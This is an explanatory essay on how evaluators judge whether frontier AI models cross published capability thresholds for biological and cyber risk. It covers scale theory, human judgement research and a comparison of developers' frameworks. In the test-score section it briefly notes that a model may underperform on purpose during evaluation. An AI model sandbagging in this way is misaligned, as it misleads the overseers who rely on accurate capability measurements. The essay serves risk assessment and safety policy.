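# Judging absolute risk from AI models when evaluators can only compare them

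## What a capability threshold asks evaluators to judge

Several companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies promising stronger safeguards once a model becomes good enough at something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons. To keep that promise, evaluators have to judge whether a new model has reached the stated threshold. Their evidence is mostly comparative, such as model B answering more questions correctly than model A, or people working with B outperforming people working without it. Neither result settles whether B is dangerous enough to need new safeguards. B can be much better than A and still harmless if A was far below the threshold, but even a small improvement may be enough to reach it if A was already close.

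A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists frameworks by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each framework centres on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. Some developers attach a set of safeguards to each threshold in advance. Others commit to a second assessment of overall risk, with safeguards in place, before they decide on release.

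One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Four of these words require an absolute judgement: "significantly", "basic", "serious" and "catastrophic". "Basic" is the easiest to judge, because the policy gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example, and evaluators can recruit people who hold one. The policy gives no figure for "significantly", so an evaluator could know that model B helps more than model A, and that model A helps more than a search engine, without knowing whether the help is significant.

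### From test score to safeguard

A developer who applies a threshold like this one relies on a series of four inferences. Evaluators infer a capability from a test score. They then infer how much that capability would help some actor, how much that help would change the probability of harm, and whether the model therefore needs the safeguard.

A model's score may be too low for reasons unrelated to ability. The model may refuse to answer, or underperform on purpose. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that evaluators may test a model with less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have. Such errors distort comparisons between models less than they distort estimates of what each model can do. If evaluators hold back two models to the same degree, the ranking can still be correct even though both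 scores are too low. Evaluators must also make an absolute judgement when they choose the score that marks the threshold. For example, they have to decide whether 70 per cent on a biology test means that the model can do the work in question.

A capable model may still provide little uplift, which is the improvement in what a person can do with the model over what they could do without it. Uplift may be small if something other than a lack of knowledge was holding the person back. In an example from the Forum's report, experts think that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices, so evaluators test whether the model can get them through laboratory procedures. In a fuller simulation, novices attempt a sequence of steps from a threat scenario, some with the model and some without, and evaluators measure the difference in success rates between the two groups.

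That difference depends on what the people without the model can use, such as internet access alone or the tools of a given year. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes OpenAI's comparison condition for biological and chemical threats, which is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The difference also depends on who is using the model, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises industry thresholds for often not specifying whether that person is a novice or an expert. Even when both are specified, a trial of this kind measures only the gap between two groups, and evaluators must again make an absolute judgement about whether that gap is large enough to count.

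Getting from uplift to harm takes facts that no test of the model supplies. In the simplest version, expected harm per year is the number of attempts, N, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, p, times the average harm of a success, H. The model then adds

N₁p₁H₁ − N₀p₀H₀

where 1 marks the world with the model and 0 the world without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model triples p from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent and leaves N and H alone. With 20 attempts a year, expected successes rise from 0.02 to 0.06, or one extra success in 25 years. With 2,000 attempts they rise from 2 to 6, four extra every year. A trial of the model's uplift would come out the same in both worlds.

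N may also change. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic justified the weapons threshold partly by arguing that the capability could greatly increase the number of actors able to do such damage. The company also saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset this.

Evaluators must still decide whether the added harm is more than anyone should accept. This is also a judgement about an absolute level, and it is partly a moral one.

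A developer can decide whether a new model needs safeguards by comparison alone in one case. If the model is less capable across the board than one already judged safe to release without safeguards, it needs none either. The Frontier Model Forum says this comparison is usually enough for models behind the frontier. By definition, a developer's newest and best model does not meet this condition.

### Rank order, intervals and ratios

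In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. His classification gives us a way to state what is missing from a comparison.

The finishing order of a race is an ordinal scale. Replacing 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 10 and 500 would lose no information, because the numbers only record who finished before whom. They don't show how far apart the runners were or whether any of them was fast. Celsius is an interval scale, because the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But its zero is a convention, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Kelvin is a ratio scale, because its zero means no heat at all. The same two temperatures are about 293 and 283 kelvin, so the warmer one is about 3.5 per cent higher.

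In Stevens's terms, an ordinal scale remains valid under any change that preserves order. An interval scale remains valid only under changes of the form x′ = ax + b, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a ratio scale only under changes of the form x′ = ax.

Eighty correct answers on a test are exactly twice forty, because counts form a ratio scale, but as a measure of ability the same scores may give only a ranking. Going from 40 to 50 might require only recall, while going from 80 to 90 might require long reasoning. Equal gains in score would then be unequal gains in ability. Stevens did not object to researchers averaging ordinal data, because the results are often useful, but he pointed out that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal.

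| Step in the chain | A typical claim | Scale it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test score to capability | The model can do this task | Ordinal, with at least one position of known meaning |
| Capability to uplift | Success rises by 20 percentage points | Interval |
| Uplift to change in harm | The model adds 0.04 expected attacks a year | Ratio |
| Change in harm to safeguard | That exceeds the acceptable limit | Ratio, in the same units as the limit |

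Judging whether something has reached a given level requires a fixed point, but not always a sophisticated scale. Stevens's own example of an ordinal scale is the hardness of minerals, and a mineral that scratches glass is harder than glass, whatever the units. A thermometer with evenly spaced but unnumbered marks is an interval instrument, but it has no fixed point. Someone reading it could find that today is four marks warmer than yesterday without learning whether a pond will freeze. Much evaluation evidence is roughly like a reading from this thermometer, or from a worse one whose marks are unevenly spaced.

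The step from uplift to harm demands the most from evaluators. Multiplying attempts, probabilities and damage makes sense only if each is measured from a true zero, and a ranking of models provides no such measurements.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A developer could also write the limit directly in terms of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits risk itself, usually as a probability together with a size of harm. A capability threshold uses what the model can do as a proxy for risk, and sets the limit on that.

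Older industries use risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), this is because there is little historical data, models may fail in unprecedented ways, and it is hard to predict how a model will interact with society. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can draw on empirical data and well-understood failures. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise between risk thresholds, which developers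 cannot yet apply reliably, and limits on the computing power used in training, which are simple to measure but only loosely connected with danger.

The compromise is reasonable, but someone still has to judge the risk, and most of that judgement now happens when the threshold is written. The Forum defines a capability threshold as the abilities at which a model without safeguards may pose unacceptable risk. So whoever wrote the threshold must already have reasoned from capability through uplift to harm, and concluded that the harm would be too great. If they did that well, evaluators only have to check whether the model has the ability. Koessler and colleagues suggest basing this reasoning on risk models, which are explicit accounts of how a capability would lead to harm and how likely each step is.

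Current practice falls some way short of that, judging by the findings of Ziosi and colleagues. They find that the capability approach often neglects outside factors such as who the attackers are. Safeguards are then hard to justify or calibrate because they aren't based on a concrete scenario of harm. Developers also often leave out a safety margin for errors in testing. When drafters leave a word like "significantly" undefined, evaluators have to decide what it means in the weeks before a release.

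Developers have repeatedly had to make such judgments. Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because rising test results meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training who tried to make weapons. Ruling out a threshold means showing that a model is below it, which is a different task from showing that it is above. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI later concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level above the "High" rating it had given earlier models.

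### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the probability and size of harm, stated without reference to another model. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists, including other developers' models. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, a new one may be quite dangerous in absolute terms but add almost no marginal risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models, those whose trained parameters are public.

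Koessler and colleagues think that marginal risk is usually the better quantity to limit where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one, such as AI systems that escape human control. They add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks. Marginal risk in this sense is still an absolute quantity, such as the number of extra deaths a year or the amount of extra damage. A developer who offers "B is only slightly better than A" as a statement of marginal risk has only compared two models, and has skipped most of the steps needed to estimate the extra harm.

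Evaluators also have to decide what baseline to subtract. It could be the world before current AI systems or the world with them, and the latter could include the developer's own earlier models or only those of competitors. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use several baselines, including human performance, the company's previous model and rivals' models. Two companies with identical models and test results could therefore report different marginal risks. If the baseline rises with every release, the total risk can also keep growing while each reported increase looks small. Koessler and colleagues worry that if the baseline counts systems that competitors are expected to release, each company might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

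In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. In the 2026 version, it argues that the total risk depends on several developers, and that if a careful one stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

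GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy's recommendations include a "strong argument", at certain thresholds, that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, and that Anthropic does not commit to following them unilaterally. The "strong argument" standard combines relative and absolute risk, because evaluators need a baseline to compare against and a level at which to call an increase significant. Anthropic has also committed to publishing Risk Reports that assess the overall level of risk, so its evaluators cannot assess only marginal risk.

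## How well people judge levels and differences

Evidence suggests that people can roughly judge absolute levels, such as whether a model gives "significant" help, when they share a scale and some examples. If they could only rank models, evaluators could not apply a capability threshold directly. Psychologists and exam researchers have long suspected that people are much better at relative judgements, such as which of two models helps more, but people's rankings can be badly wrong too.

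### Tones, lines and salt water

In a typical experiment on absolute judgement, a person hears one tone at a time from a fixed set and has to say which one it was. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) collected results from several such experiments. In one of them, Pollack used tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second and told listeners the right answer after every attempt. Listeners never confused the tones when the set had two or three, rarely did when it had four, and often did when it had five or more.

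Miller expressed the limit in bits. Picking out one of N equally likely options takes log₂N bits, so two options take one bit and eight take three. Pollack's listeners conveyed at most about 2.5 bits per answer, or roughly six tones (2^2.5 ≈ 5.7), however many tones he added. The equivalent number was about five for loudness and four for the saltiness of water. The highest was 10 to 15, for the position of a pointer along a line.

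Poor hearing doesn't explain this, because widening the range of the tones hardly helped people name them. Someone who can name five high tones in one session and five low tones in another still can't name all ten when they are mixed in a single session.

There are exceptions. Miller mentions people with absolute pitch, who can name 50 or 60 tones, and almost everyone recognises hundreds of faces. Faces differ in many ways at once, as did the sounds in an experiment by Pollack and a colleague, who varied six properties together. Listeners could identify about 150 kinds of sound, although adding properties generally makes people less accurate on each one.

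Judging whether a model is above or below a capability threshold requires remembering where the threshold is, even though the answer is only one bit, well within Miller's limit. Stewart, Brown and Chater argued in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005) that people barely remember such boundaries. They describe an experiment in which listeners sorted tones into a low and a high category. The task would have been trivial for anyone who could keep the boundary in mind, but listeners were accurate only when the preceding tone settled the answer, for example when a tone was lower than one they already knew to be low. Like a developer's comparison with a model already judged safe, this inference works in only one direction, so it can't classify a tone that is higher than a low one.

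Stewart and colleagues propose that people identify a tone by taking the correct answer for the previous one and adding the difference they think they heard. In one experiment that supports this, listeners identified eight levels of loudness from sounds that were randomly either pure tones or hisses. When the type of sound changed, the previous sound influenced the answer less, but accuracy also fell. This suggests that listeners relied on the comparison, because weakening the previous sound's influence should have improved accuracy if that sound had only distracted them from a reliable absolute judgement.

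Other results show that people do keep some memory of levels. When researchers changed the loudness of a whole set of sounds from one day to the next, people's answers shifted towards the previous day's labels. Stewart and colleagues concede that people may have some absolute memory, but that it may be poor, or available but unused.

In *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, Guest, Adelman and Kent doubt that people rely on the previous item at all. They showed 16 students lines of eight different lengths, one at a time, and asked how many steps each line was from the one before. The students were right only 35 per cent of the time when the line had not changed, and did no better than chance (12.5 per cent) on the largest changes. In a second experiment, students matched a line to one of eight on the screen, and their errors resembled those of people naming lines from memory. Guest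 and colleagues conclude that people probably compare each line with remembered examples of the whole set.

Both sides of this dispute accept that people's answers are poor, but they disagree about how people reach them. If people compare with remembered examples, evaluators who know a good range of settled cases may judge levels better than those who know only the last model. The students also had to judge the size of a difference, which is harder than saying which line is longer. An evaluator who calls model B "much" more capable than model A is making this harder kind of judgement.

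### Lawsuits and dollars

Judging a company's misconduct is closer to an evaluator's work than naming tones is, because it involves weighing several facts rather than perceiving a physical quantity. In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) gave 899 jury-eligible Texans ten short cases in which an injured customer sued a company. Exxon funded the study. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and a second rated how severely the company should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group set punitive damages in dollars.

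The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random for each of 28 versions of the cases and taking the median. They repeated this with fresh draws to see how well two independent sets of juries would agree.

| What jurors had to give | Correlation between sets of 12-person juries | Correlation between sets of 30-person juries |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
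| Damages in dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In the case with the most severe punishment ratings, the median award was $2 million, but the 95 per cent range for simulated juries was $500,000 to $15 million.

The study compared a scale from 0 to 6, with both ends labelled, to a scale with no upper limit. People agreed well on the 0 to 6 scores. Those scores are ratings of a level, so this agreement counts against the idea that people can rank but not rate.

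Two sets of scores can correlate highly even when they disagree about levels, because a constant gap between them doesn't affect the correlation. Women and men put the cases in almost the same order, but women rated the behaviour about half a point more outrageous on average. If a rule had required action at 4 points or above, a panel of women would probably have acted in more cases than a panel of men. Sunstein and colleagues note that people agreed more on the ranking than on the absolute numbers.

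*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), the technical account of the study, describes erratic awards as typical of judgements on unbounded scales. Laboratory researchers usually deal with this by fixing a reference point, or modulus. For example, they play one noise, assign it a score of 5, and ask people to score other noises relative to it. Without a modulus, people choose their own. One person may score a noise 200 where another scores it 10. If the first person then scores the next noise 500, the second person will probably score it about 25. They differ only in the unit, since both judge the second noise to be two and a half times as loud as the first.

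A modulus is an anchor, a case whose level is known or agreed and which is used to fix positions on a scale. Anchors can help outside the laboratory too. Sunstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's awards for pain and suffering varied much less once they knew the average award for similar injuries or had seen four examples.

Seeing other cases also affected ratings on the bounded scale. Participants each judged one case before seeing any others, and they tended to rate it near the middle. Once they had cases to compare, they rated serious ones as more serious and mild ones as milder. The effect was much smaller than the problem with dollar amounts, but it suggests that someone who assesses only one model may rate it near the middle regardless of what it can do.

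In a later study with more than 3,000 people in over 500 mock juries, Kahneman and colleagues found that deliberation made dollar awards less predictable, because it raised the large ones and lowered the small ones. Combining more independent answers had earlier raised agreement on dollar awards from 0.42 to 0.80. This gives evaluation teams some reason to collect experts' numerical estimates before the experts discuss them.

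### Exam questions

Nobody knows the correct punitive award, so the jury studies can measure only whether people agree. Exam questions allow a stricter test, because once thousands of pupils have sat a paper, researchers know how hard each question was and can check experts' judgements against the results.

A common way to set a pass mark is to have experts estimate how candidates who are barely good enough to pass would do on each question. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, tested whether 26 teachers could do this for a 50-question science test taken by the 724 sixth-grade pupils they taught. Their estimates were more accurate for the whole group than for the borderline pupils, but not very accurate for either. Impara and Plake conclude that if experts can't make these estimates, pass marks based on them are open to question.

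These teachers knew the pupils and were judging an ordinary school test, advantages that AI evaluators often lack. An evaluator applying a weapons threshold may have to imagine how well a person with basic technical training would do with a model's help, without having watched such a person try.

In *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, Bramley (2020) writes that earlier research, including Impara and Plake's, suggests experts are better at ranking questions by difficulty than at estimating scores. He adds that judges tend to overestimate the difficulty of easy questions and underestimate the difficulty of hard ones, so their estimates bunch together.

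Regular errors can be corrected if some true values are known. Suppose a judge expects 40 per cent of pupils to answer one question correctly and 60 per cent to answer another, and the real figures are 20 and 80. The line through those two points is x′ = 3x − 100, so the judge's estimate of 55 per cent for a third question becomes 65. This works only if the judge's errors follow a straight line and someone has real results for at least two questions, because those results determine how far to stretch the estimates.

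The most direct challenge to the superiority of ranking is Benton's *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?* (2020). Benton used the results of an earlier study in which judges saw two mathematics questions at a time and chose the harder one, and a statistical model combined their choices into a scale of difficulty. He compared this scale with the real results on six papers for the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16. More than 5,000 candidates took each paper.

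The correlations between judged and real difficulty ranged in size from only 0.26 to 0.57. On most papers, the judges' comparisons predicted difficulty about as well as a single pupil's answers did, and five pupils' answers would almost certainly have predicted it better. Predictions based on the comparisons typically missed a question's average score by a little under 20 percentage points, while guessing the paper's average for every question would have missed by around 22.

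Benton did not ask the same judges to estimate scores directly, so his study does not show which method is better. But Bramley gives 0.6 as a typical correlation in published studies of direct estimates. The papers and judges differ, so the two figures are only loosely comparable, but they don't suggest that comparing pairs makes experts much more accurate.

Benton also explains why correlations like these can mislead. If the papers had included a few sums with single-digit numbers, the judges would have spotted these easy questions and the correlation would have risen, even though the judges would have been no better at separating questions of similar difficulty. Likewise, evaluators who correctly rank five generations of AI models may still be unable to rank two models released a month apart.

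### Applying the evidence to AI evaluators

All this evidence comes from judgments of tones, lines, lawsuits and exam questions, so any conclusion about people who assess AI models is an inference. How well the evidence applies to them depends largely on what feedback and reference points they have.

Evaluators get good feedback at the start of the chain from test score to safeguard. They can find out within hours whether a model completes a task, and a trial with human participants eventually shows whether the model helped them. Feedback lets people discover a regular error and correct for it. A weather forecaster, who makes hundreds of forecasts a year, can check whether it rains on about 70 per cent of the days she gave a 70 per cent chance. But feedback does not guarantee good judgement. Pollack's listeners got it after every tone and could still identify only about six tones reliably.

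Evaluators learn almost nothing from experience about the probability of rare catastrophes. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 a year and another puts it at one in 10,000. The first estimate implies a 99.0 per cent chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies a 99.9 per cent chance. Ten such years would therefore barely favour one estimate over the other, even though they differ by a factor of ten.

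Without feedback, it is also risky to judge each model only against the last. In the listening experiments, the researcher gave the correct answer after every tone, so a mistake on one tone did not carry over to the next. Evaluators who work out each model's level from the previous model's get no such correction. If every comparison has an independent error of about 5 points on some scale, the typical error after 16 releases is 5 × √16, or 20 points. If they also understate every improvement by 2 points, those understatements add up to 32 points.

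Many thresholds also lack a modulus. One evaluator may take "significantly" to mean doubling a novice's chance of success, and another may take it to mean a tenfold increase. The evaluators need to agree on a definition or on examples, like the earlier awards shown to jurors in the pain and suffering experiment, because more testing won't settle the disagreement.

Even if evaluators only rank the models, a panel may not have a consistent ranking to report. If one evaluator ranks three models A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which forms a cycle. This can easily happen when the models have different strengths and each evaluator cares most about a different strength. Asking about each ability separately makes such a cycle less likely. It also suits Miller's finding, about sounds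 that vary in several ways, that people can make many crude judgements at once even though they make few fine ones.

Experts can also agree on a ranking and all be wrong. If every evaluator believes that novices fail for lack of knowledge when they fail for lack of laboratory skill, they will all rank the most knowledgeable model highest, and their agreement will look like accuracy. Benton could detect his judges' errors only because thousands of pupils had answered the questions.

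The premise that people can only rank is therefore too strong for designing AI evaluations. A rough judgement of level deserves some weight when several people make it independently, using a scale with described ends and known cases for comparison. An unaided numerical estimate of the probability or size of a catastrophe deserves much less weight, since it may mostly reflect the reference point the estimator happened to choose. A ranking does not depend on that choice in the same way, but evaluators should still check it against what people manage to do with the models.

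## Wording a threshold that can be judged

People agree more about levels when they share a scale and examples, so the wording of a threshold partly determines whether two evaluators will reach the same verdict. A complete threshold specifies six things: the actor, the task the actor attempts, the comparison condition, the size of the effect the model must have, the severity of the harm that could follow, and how confident evaluators must be. If drafters leave one out, evaluators have to fill it in themselves, and even careful evaluators may do so differently.

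### Biological weapons

Anthropic's policy (last revised July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) each have a threshold for attackers with limited skills or resources.

| Part | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | OpenAI, "High" | Google, "uplift level 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
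| Task | Make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon, then use it | Create a known biological or chemical threat | "Reference scenarios" for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks |
| Comparison condition | None given | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No generative AI |
| Size of effect | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful" assistance that enables success | Enough uplift to add expected harm at the stated severity |
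| Severity | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | "Severe scale" |

None of the three thresholds includes a required level of confidence.

A physics graduate counts as an actor under Anthropic's wording but probably not under OpenAI's, because OpenAI specifies a relevant background. Google describes the attackers' resources instead of their skills, so a poorly funded group with an experienced microbiologist would count under its wording. A model that helped only such experts could reach Google's threshold without reaching Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

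The tasks also end at different points. OpenAI's threshold covers creating a threat, while Anthropic's also covers using it. A model that gets novices through production but can't help them afterwards could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold and still fall short of Anthropic's.

Neither "significantly" nor "meaningful" comes with a number, but OpenAI's wording is a little more specific because the assistance must enable novices to succeed. A model that only halves the time taken by a novice who would have succeeded anyway has helped, but it hasn't enabled the success. Google's threshold is in effect a risk threshold written as a capability threshold. Any amount of uplift meets it if that uplift adds expected harm "at severe scale", so besides running a trial of the model, evaluators need to know how many people would try and how much damage they would do.

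OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to satisfy Californian and European law, pairs the same capability with a much lower severity. The second of its three tiers repeats the "High" biological wording almost exactly, but the framework covers risks starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. An attack that killed 200 people would count as severe under this document but not under the first.

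The second document adds examples for each tier, which could serve as rough anchors. One example of second-tier help is information similar to what a novice would get by talking to an expert. But some of the examples overlap. The first tier includes troubleshooting common failures, and the second includes "accurate and successful troubleshooting", so two evaluators who watched a model solve the same problem could place it in different tiers.

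### Choosing the comparison condition

The choice of comparison condition can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that 16 per cent of novices complete a set of laboratory tasks with a new model. With the tools of 2021, 4 per cent would have done so. Today, 6 per cent do so with all generative AI blocked, and 10 per cent do so with ordinary internet access ("internet only"), which includes AI answers in search results and pages written by AI. The model's uplift is then 12, 10 or 6 percentage points, depending on the comparison. If the threshold were 8 points, the model would reach it under the first two conditions but not under "internet only".

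OpenAI's choice of 2021 as the baseline means that a new model's uplift can't shrink just because earlier models had already made novices more capable. But 2021 conditions get harder to recreate every year. Search engines have changed, scientists have published five more years of papers, and many potential trial participants have learned part of what they know from chatbots. Evaluators can restrict the comparison group to archived material, or estimate how well people would have done in 2021, but that estimate relies on the unaided judgement that the trial was supposed to replace.

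A comparison with 2021 also counts progress that has nothing to do with AI. If a 2025 paper describes a better laboratory method and the model explains it, the method's whole benefit counts as uplift. Google's condition avoids this because a comparison group without generative AI could still read the paper. The condition doesn't completely remove AI's influence, since AI has written some of what is now on the internet.

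Google takes other companies' models into account later, when it decides on release. If a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This order is sensible because the threshold stays fixed and outsiders can see when a company has released a dangerous model partly because others had done so. Anthropic similarly promises to say when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the total. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report containing that argument.

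### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has a separate threshold for weapons that nobody has made before. Until May 2026, it covered AI systems that could "significantly help threat actors", such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to make and use weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes like COVID-19.

The version that took effect on 26 May covers systems that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to such weapons. A model meets the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to get all the way from design to deployment, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes clarify most of the vague terms. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, "a small number" might mean hundreds,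 and "otherwise" might mean a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

There is a good case for the change. Almost any capable assistant significantly helps a team of scientists, if only by summarising papers and writing code, so evaluators who took the old wording literally could have applied it to models that nobody considered dangerous. The new wording gives evaluators something more specific to look for. Its comparison condition is also easier to recreate than OpenAI's, because a company can keep a 2023 model but not the whole internet of 2021. Anthropic did not loosen every part of the threshold, since it lowered the required damage from "far beyond" COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

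Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published two days later, describes the change as a clarification. The company believes that its earlier arguments for why models did not cross the old threshold would also show that they don't cross the new one. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company concedes in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that concession would have left only the severity of the damage to argue about, so the two wordings could well lead to different conclusions about the same model.

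In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the new threshold covers only one route to harm. He accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but he worries about ignoring the others. For example, a team that already has a specialist might use a model to test many more designs, which would increase the danger without replacing anyone.

He also objects to changing the rules at all. Companies make these commitments in advance because they will be tempted to rationalise when a release is near. Mowshowitz now expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way round it. He accepts that rules can sometimes be relaxed, since otherwise nobody would risk writing strict ones, but he wants changes to require much stronger justification, especially when they respond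 to a pending event.

The timing is only weak evidence that Anthropic changed the threshold to get a model through. Opus 4.8 was less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already judged under the old wording, so Opus 4.8 probably didn't need a new threshold. The objection matters more for the stronger models that followed. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic moved the goalposts in assessing one of them, Mythos 5, although he adds that the company put very strict filters on biology. Anthropic could have answered much of this criticism by judging its next few models under both wordings.

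Mowshowitz's views also lend the rewording some support. He is not very worried by a study that found 1.42 times uplift, because AI will speed up nearly all mental work. He worries about speed-ups of ten times or more, or people doing things they previously couldn't do at all. "Functionally substitute" is closer to that concern than "significantly help" was.

The new wording is still hard to apply. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, finds that Anthropic's verdict rested mostly on the model's failure to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice when people tested it. Those tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If only a few hundred people have the relevant expertise, few are qualified to judge whether a model can replace it.

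### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold describes what a model can do, without naming an actor or a comparison condition. The model must remove obstacles that now limit the scale of cyberattacks, either by running whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. Evaluators still have to interpret both quoted phrases. In its second document, OpenAI adds an actor by requiring the model to give substantial uplift to "small organizations".

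Google's cyber threshold, like its biological one, depends on added expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google's. This could happen if the model automated attacks that few people wanted to carry out, or that caused little damage when they succeeded. The paper then translates such wording into expected annual harm.

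Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy listed cyber operations as a possible danger but left the threshold and safeguards undecided. The company dropped the category in February 2026. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to include, but he finds the omission odd and thinks a developer has to deal with cyberattacks in practice.

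In April 2026 this difference meant that OpenAI had a threshold for judging its model's result on a cyberattack test, while Anthropic had none for a model that did at least as well. The test simulates a corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Evaluators had tested successive models on it, and none released before that month had completed an attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in April that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed 3 of 10, and a more recent evaluation put it at 6 of 10.

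These scores are better evidence that both models had reached a new level than that Mythos Preview was ahead. In April the models differed by a single run. Even with the later score included, two equally good models would show a gap this large by chance about one time in six. Anterola and colleagues report that both models averaged 22 steps, so a threshold based on average progress would have treated them alike.

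The threshold did not determine every decision either. OpenAI was already using its "High" safeguards before GPT-5.5. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking, published in March, as the company's first general-purpose model with those safeguards. Anthropic delayed the wider release of Mythos Preview although no threshold required it to. But Anthropic could have decided otherwise, and outsiders had no published standard to check its decision against.

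OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold does not specify how confident the company must be that a model has reached it. If a model reaches the threshold, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the threshold doesn't make clear whether the same applies when OpenAI merely can't rule out that a model has reached it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for a coming model, Astra. It tightened its security and paused the internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements, so that development could continue safely. That document comes closer to answering the question, since OpenAI reports in it that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

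Anterola and colleagues propose a more exact trigger: a model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of complete attacks on the simulated network was distinguishable from zero. Evaluators would fix the computing budget, test software and number of runs in advance. The budget matters because models do better when they can process more text, and the researchers found no sign that the improvement levels off. A model that fails all ten runs on one budget might succeed on a larger one.

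They would require the lower end of a confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the results) to be above zero, so that a single lucky run couldn't decide the matter. The interval they chose, Clopper–Pearson, doesn't prevent that, because its lower end rises above zero as soon as a model completes one run. One success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent, which meets the requirement.

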